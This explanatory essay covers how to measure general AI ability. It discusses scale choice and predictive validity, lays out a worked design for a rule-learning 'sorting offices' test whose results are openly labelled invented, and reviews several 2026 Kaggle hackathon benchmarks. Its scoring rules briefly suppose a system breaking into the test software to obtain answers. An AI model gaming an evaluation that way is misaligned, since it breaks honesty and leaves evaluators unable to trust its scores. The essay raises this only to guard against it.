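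Measuring ability as A = e^θ instead of θ leaves the predicted chances of success unchanged. But if three successive AI models have θ values of 0, 1 and 2, their A values are 1, 2.7 and 7.4, so progress looks steady on the θ scale and accelerating on the A scale. No test result could show which scale is right. Claims that AI progress is speeding up on such an index therefore need support from a measure with natural units, such as the number of paid projects a system can complete.

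### Whether cognitive results predict real work

Burnell and colleagues have theoretical reasons to expect each of their ten faculties to matter in practice. For example, they predict that a system that can't plan will struggle with long tasks, and one with poor social understanding will do badly in complex interactions with people. They say researchers still need to demonstrate these links.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* includes a partial test of whether a general score predicts a measure closer to real work. According to notes by chrisg777, the paper compares models' combined capability scores with METR's time horizons for software tasks. The combined score fitted the horizons better than a typical single benchmark did. The median single benchmark accounted for 62% of the variation between models.

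This evidence is encouraging but limited. Some single benchmarks did better than the median, but none of those had more than 13 models in common with METR's data. If 13 models give a figure of 62%, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 87%. Time also complicates the comparison. Epoch AI cites METR's horizons and FrontierMath as examples of measures that correlate highly over the years even though current models differ on them. The comparison also covers only general capability and software tasks, so it can't show whether memory, planning or social understanding matters for other kinds of work.

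A better study would measure the faculties in many systems released at about the same time, then give those systems work such as the tasks in GDPval or the Remote Labor Index. Researchers could check whether planning scores predict success on long projects better than an overall score does. If they don't, the separate planning score may still help a developer find a fault, but it adds nothing to the forecast. A study of all ten faculties at once would need far more than 13 systems, because ten scores could closely fit the results of so few systems by chance.

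Hawkins is sceptical of inventing tests from intuitions about intelligence. AI has repeatedly mastered tasks of this kind, from board games to conversation, without becoming able to do a complete human job. One of his alternatives is a simulated office job in which a system processes documents according to a manual whose rules occasionally conflict. When they do, the system has to ask for more information or refer the case to a manager. The evaluator can make the task harder by not warning the system which rules conflict.

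Evaluators could also use Hawkins's office job to check whether a metacognition test is valid. If it is, systems that score well on the test should refer more of the impossible cases and fewer of the routine ones. Tests of faculties such as metacognition are still needed alongside direct tests of work, because nobody can test every job in advance, and success at processing documents is evidence only about similar jobs.

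### Stating a prediction and publishing the result

McPherson says one advantage of benchmarks is that their results can be shown to correlate with performance on future tests, but he gives no data. Anyone who claims that a test measures general ability should have to provide such data. Before seeing the results on new tasks, the evaluator should state which tasks the score is supposed to predict, how well each system will do on them, and what result would count against the claim. The evaluator should then publish the outcome, including any failures.

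The prediction should also have to beat a simple alternative. Suppose an evaluator uses a system's profile to predict a 90% chance of success on each of five new tasks and a 30% chance on each of five others. The system completes four of the first group and one of the second. A standard way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (predicted chance − result)², where the result is 1 for success and 0 for failure

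The profile's predictions score 0.17, where lower is better. If the system's average on earlier tests was 60%, predicting 60% for every task would score 0.26. So the profile predicted these results better than the average did, though ten tasks are too few to rule out luck.

The choice of new tasks determines how much a successful prediction shows. ADeLe's results suggest that it is fairly easy to predict performance on new questions from a familiar benchmark. To support a claim about general ability, a test should predict performance on tasks that differ in subject, format and length. People other than the test's designers should choose these tasks, since designers may favour ones that resemble their own test. If the predictions hold for written questions but fail for week-long projects, the evaluator should say that the test measures ability at written questions.

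## A worked design for a test that several frameworks can use

The test in this section checks whether a system can learn a few unfamiliar rules from examples, apply them to new cases, and remember them a week later. Several frameworks require this ability, so one set of results can be useful to all of them. Nobody has run the test, and the results below are invented.

### The sorting offices

The test-taker works in a series of imaginary sorting offices. Every parcel has a colour, a shape, a size, a destination and a stamp that is either whole or torn, and it has to go down one of four chutes. Each office has its own rules, which the test-taker never sees. In one office they are:

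1. Blue and green parcels go down chute 1 or 2, and red and yellow parcels go down chute 3 or 4.
2. Within each pair of chutes, round parcels take the lower number and square parcels the higher.
3. A torn stamp moves a parcel to the same position in the other pair.

So a round blue parcel goes down chute 1 if its stamp is whole and chute 3 if its stamp is torn. Size and destination don't matter in this office, though they may in another.

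In each office, the test-taker sorts 30 practice parcels, seeing the correct chute after each one, and then sorts 10 new parcels without feedback. The 20 offices give 200 scored parcels in total. Each chute is correct equally often, so guessing gives 25%.

People would confuse 20 sets of rules if they learned them all in one afternoon, so the test runs over five weekly sessions. The test-taker learns the rules of five offices in each of the first four sessions. Each session after the first begins with ten more new parcels from each of the five offices learned the week before, with no practice or feedback.

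Before writing any items, the evaluator also states what would not count as showing the ability. Remembering practice parcels doesn't count, so no new parcel repeats a combination of colour, shape and stamp from practice. Guessing the rules from general knowledge doesn't count either, so a fresh copy of the system sorts the same new parcels with no practice. If it scores well above 25%, the rules are too easy to guess. If the company's engineers retrain the system on the offices between sessions, the result doesn't count as the system's own learning.

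### Writing the generator and checking the items

A program generates the offices through automatic item generation, a method long used in tests for people. A specialist writes a template, and a computer fills it in. The evaluator controls difficulty by changing the number of rules, adding exceptions, or making the correct chute depend on the previous parcel.

Burnell and colleagues also want tasks to vary in format, because quirks of one format can raise or lower scores. So some offices describe parcels in sentences, some in pictures, and some in a table. In a pilot, the evaluator includes pairs of offices with the same rules but different wording. If people do much better on one than the other, the wording is affecting the difficulty.

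Generated items can have faults that are hard to notice. Suppose the practice parcels in the office above included torn stamps only on round parcels. The third rule might then apply to all parcels or only to round ones, and no test-taker could know which. A second program therefore lists every set of rules that fits the practice parcels and is no longer than the true set. If any of them gives a different answer from the true set for a new parcel, the evaluator discards the office.

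The evaluator also discards an office if a program can sort more than half of the new parcels correctly just by copying the answer from the most similar practice parcel. Such an office wouldn't require anyone to work out a rule.

The generator produces 60 good offices. The evaluator publishes 20 as examples, uses 20 in the test, and saves 20 for the next edition. The generator stays private until the evaluator retires the format.

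When the evaluator tests a commercial model, the model's developer could keep the private items. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how DeepMind tried to solve this kind of trust problem by running evaluations in cryptographically secure environments. Until such methods are common, the evaluator needs a written agreement that the developer will not keep or train on the items.

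### People, tools and budget

The evaluator recruits a representative sample of 300 adults with at least an upper secondary education from one named country, and records each person's level of education. Each session takes about half an hour. Participants receive a fixed fee and a small bonus for each correct parcel. The evaluator reports how many people dropped out.

ARC-AGI uses far fewer people per task. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between two and ten people attempted each ARC-AGI-2 task and two people tested the original ARC-AGI-1 private evaluation tasks. Testing with so few people can show that humans can solve a task, but it can't place a system at a human percentile.

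A language model can refer back to everything in the current session. To make the conditions similar, people see a list of their practice parcels and the correct chute for each while they sort the new ones. After the session ends, neither the people nor the system can see the list.

In the main run, neither people nor the system can search the web or run code. Running code could change the result a great deal. For example, the first-place entry in ARC Prize's first ARC-AGI-3 milestone competition in 2026 was a small open-source model that played the games by writing and running programs. A second run of the parcel test with code allowed would show how much code helps.

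Memory between sessions is harder to make equal for people and the system. People can't bring notes, but the system may use any memory built into the product, even a file of notes. The report should describe what the system stored, so that readers who object to this difference can discount the delayed result.

The system gets one answer per parcel, a fixed limit on its reasoning, and the effort setting that worked best on the public offices. Three separate copies take the whole test. The first copy's score is the official result, and the other two show how much scores vary from run to run.

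### Fixing the scoring before any run

Before anyone takes the test, the evaluator publishes the scoring rules with a date:

- The main score is the share of the 200 new parcels that the test-taker sorts correctly, and a missing answer is wrong.
- Practice is sufficient once the test-taker has sorted eight of the last ten practice parcels correctly. Someone who guesses has less than a 1% chance of reaching this standard in an office.
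- If an office turns out to be faulty, the evaluator removes it from everyone's results.
- If the system obtains the rules or answers by breaking into the test software, its answers in that office count as wrong, and the report also gives the score without that office.
- The report states which other tasks the scores should predict, such as Hawkins's simulated office job.

The date on which a test's rules are filed matters as much as the rules themselves. *The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026) tests whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. It documents the hypotheses, exact penalty thresholds and deviations from the plan, which is more than many benchmarks do. However, the file containing them has "retroactive" in its name, and a plan filed after the results are known can't show that they had no influence on the rules.

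Before the runs, an independent programmer works out every answer again from the written rules and compares the results with the official answers. After the runs, an independent auditor re-marks a random sample of answers and reads the system's records for signs of cheating.

### How precise the results can be

Suppose the system sorts 140 of the 200 new parcels correctly, which is 70%. If the parcels were independent, the 95% margin of error would be:

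1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 200) = 0.064, or about 6 percentage points

The system's true score would then probably be between 64% and 76%. The evaluator would need four times as many parcels to halve the margin.

But the parcels in one office aren't independent, because a test-taker who misses the rule about torn stamps will get most of the torn parcels wrong. A safer method treats each office as a single result. If the system's scores in the 20 offices have a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin is:

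2.09 × 20 ÷ √20 = 9.3, or about 9 points

(The multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.09 because there are only 20 results.) Adding parcels in the same offices would narrow the margin only a little, since even an unlimited number would leave it at about 7 points. Adding offices would narrow it more, but people would have to attend more sessions.

The number of people limits the comparison with humans in a similar way. If a system does better than half of a random sample of 300 people, the margin of error for its percentile is:

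1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 300) = 0.057, or about 6 percentile points

Only about three of the 300 people would be above the 99th percentile of the population, so the test can't reliably identify a system at that level.

### One record, four readings

The table shows an invented record for one system.

| Measure | System | People |
|---|---|---|
| New parcels sorted correctly, same session | 70%, give or take 9 points | Average 62%, standard deviation 14 |
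| People the system outperformed, same session | 216 of 300 | – |
| New parcels sorted correctly, a week later | 40% | Average 50% |
| People the system outperformed, a week later | 84 of 300 | – |
| Score without any practice | 25%, from a fresh copy | 25% expected from guessing |
| Practice parcels needed to reach the standard, median | 18 | 22 |

**Levels of AGI.** The system did better than 72% of people in the same session, which puts it in the Competent range (the 50th to 89th percentile). The task needs no special training, so the reference population includes almost any adult who can follow the instructions. If the system's true score were between 61% and 79%, and people's scores followed a bell curve, its percentile could be anywhere from about the 47th to the 89th, so the Competent rating isn't certain. The real range is probably narrower, because people sorted the same parcels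 and an unusually hard set of offices would have lowered their scores too.

A week later, the system scored at the 28th percentile. The evaluator had defined the ability to include remembering the rules after a week, so the system doesn't reach Competent on this task. It would have if the definition had covered only the first session. Either rating would apply only to this task, since a general rating would require results from a wide range of other tasks.

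Under **A Definition of AGI**, the same-session result is evidence about on-the-spot reasoning, which includes working out rules and adapting to feedback, and the delayed result is evidence about long-term memory storage. Neither percentage converts into points, so 70% of parcels doesn't mean seven of the ten points for reasoning. To assign points, an assessor would need results from the other tasks in both domains and a comparison with well-educated adults. If the education records show that 100 of the 300 people have degrees, the evaluator can compare the system with those 100 alone, but the margin around the median grows to about 10 percentile points.

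**DeepMind's profile.** The record provides evidence about two of the ten faculties, learning and memory. To separate them, the evaluator can calculate how much of the original gain over guessing remains after a week:

System: (40 − 25) ÷ (70 − 25) = 33%

People: (50 − 25) ÷ (62 − 25) = 68%

The system learned the rules better than most people, but it remembered about half as much of what it learned as they did, proportionally, so its main weakness here is memory.

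This is only part of what a profile needs. Burnell and colleagues list six kinds of learning, and the parcel test mainly covers two of them, forming concepts and learning from the consequences of one's actions. It doesn't test learning by watching someone else or learning a new language. Their list for memory also includes recalling particular events, remembering to do something at the right moment, and discarding outdated information. Each of these abilities would need its own tasks before the evaluator could give the system a percentile for learning or memory as a whole.

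**Chollet's learning efficiency.** The system needed 18 practice parcels to reach the standard, and the median person needed 22. If both started with no knowledge of the solution, faced equally difficult generalisation and got the same amount of information from each parcel, the system would be 22 ÷ 18, or about 1.2, times as efficient as the median person.

This reading needs the most extra data. The fresh copy's score of 25% shows that the system hadn't already learned these rules, but not whether it had trained on millions of similar puzzles. Such training would make the rules much easier to find without raising the score before practice. Only the developer could measure its effect, for example by training another copy without puzzles of this kind. Without that measurement, the evaluator can say that the system needed less practice than the median person, but not that it is a more intelligent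 learner in Chollet's sense.

Even with perfect data, the test covers only a narrow task in which the feedback is always right and every parcel has one correct chute. A high score therefore can't show that a system is an AGI or that it could do a job. If the system can read the parcels correctly, a score that stays near 25% after practice is more informative, because most people learn something under the same conditions.

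### The 2026 Kaggle hackathon

Real test designers have tried to measure similar abilities with much less money and time. In 2026, DeepMind and Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, held a hackathon alongside DeepMind's cognitive framework. Entrants had from 17 March to 16 April to build a benchmark for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions or social cognition, according to Burnell and colleagues. Four grand prizes of $25,000 each made up half of the $200,000 in prize money, and awards for the five tracks, one for each ability, made up the other half.

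#### GAUGE

GAUGE, one of the four grand-prize winners, tests metacognition. Eros Innovation's *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026) says that company researchers Arjun Thilak R. and Ramkumar M. V. tested eight models on mathematics, logic and factual knowledge. Their three-stage procedure examines how accurately a model judges its own confidence, whether it behaves differently when unsure, and whether its confidence and decisions are connected. A model might report only 30% confidence and still answer when it should have declined or referred the question to a person. The announcement gives no scores and mentions no human baseline, so it doesn't show how the models compare with people.

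The parcel test doesn't measure metacognition, but it could do so with a small change. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by another prizewinner, suggests inferring a model's confidence from bets rather than asking for it. For example, a correct answer could earn 1 point, a wrong one lose 3, and a pass earn 0. If p is the chance of being right, answering has an expected value of:

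p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 = 4p − 3

This is positive only if p is above 75%, so a test-taker who wants the most points should answer only when more than 75% confident. The method assumes that the test-taker understands the bet and values all points equally. A cautious person, for example, might skip a question even when 80% confident.

#### Turn Bench

Turn Bench, which won a prize in the executive functions track, consists of two sets of simple games. In the Farm Games, a player either gathers resources each turn or spends several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. The goal changes partway through, so the player may need to change strategy. The Battle Games are a simplified version of Pokémon in which the player has to discover which creatures are strong against which others. In some versions, these strengths reverse during the game.

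The designer wanted games with simple rules and one clear winning strategy, so that a loss would reveal a particular weakness. In one game, Anthropic's Claude Haiku spent five days on a farm it could no longer finish in time. It called this a critical mistake, then decided it had to finish what it had started. In another game, Qwen3-30B found the best match-up on its third turn but kept testing worse ones until about turn 13, when the strengths reversed.

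Turn Bench has eight game variants with 100 scenarios each, but scenarios of the same variant share a winning strategy, so they are not 800 independent tests. All five human testers found the Battle Games trivial, which suggests that these games are easy for people, but five testers are too few to estimate a percentile.

Cost also affected the scoring. Each game could take more than 20 turns, with long written reasoning at every turn, so the software stopped a game once the model could no longer win. In the Farm Games, it also awarded a win as soon as the model switched to the right strategy, because models that switched almost always went on to win. But this rule gives full credit to a model that would have made a mistake later. An evaluator could play a random sample of these early wins to the end and report how often the model failed to win.

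The designer says that Turn Bench does not closely match real work and has not been shown to give the same results when the prompts change. The parcel test would not closely match real work either, but varying its wording and format would partly address the second weakness.

#### What the other entries show about measurement

*Prajna-Bench* (2026), an entry in the metacognition track, ranked seven models on 100 items each and repeated the test three times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 0.58 and GPT-5.4 second with 0.53. These scores combine several measures, but if they were simple shares of correct answers, each would have a margin of error of about 10 points. By that rough estimate, the order of the top two could easily be due to chance. Repeating the test reduces the variation between runs, but not the uncertainty from using only 100 items.

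*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes another entrant's test, in which models schedule work shifts. Software calculates the best possible schedule, so the evaluator can measure how far each answer falls short instead of marking it subjectively. The parcel test has the same advantage because every parcel has a correct chute that a program can verify.

Outside checking is harder in a competition with many entries. nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* reports complaints that an AI system had written one of the grand-prize entries. The article is an opinion piece and doesn't name the entry or show any of its text, so it is weak evidence that the entry was bad. Solving each item independently would be a better check than guessing who wrote it, since both people and AI systems can write sound or faulty items.

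A public competition also makes it hard to keep items private. AI Engineer's summary of a talk given during the hackathon describes open-source results as part of the intended outcome. A hackathon could ask entrants to publish some examples, like the parcel test's 20 public offices, and give the organisers a separate set for official scores.

On 24 November 2026, DeepMind launched another benchmark on Kaggle, Humanity's First Exam, which tests reliability with 544 prompts (Kelly, 2026, *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*). Rojas (2026) says in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that a model has to answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time. A three-week hackathon offers $50,000 in prizes for finding tasks that leading models still fail.
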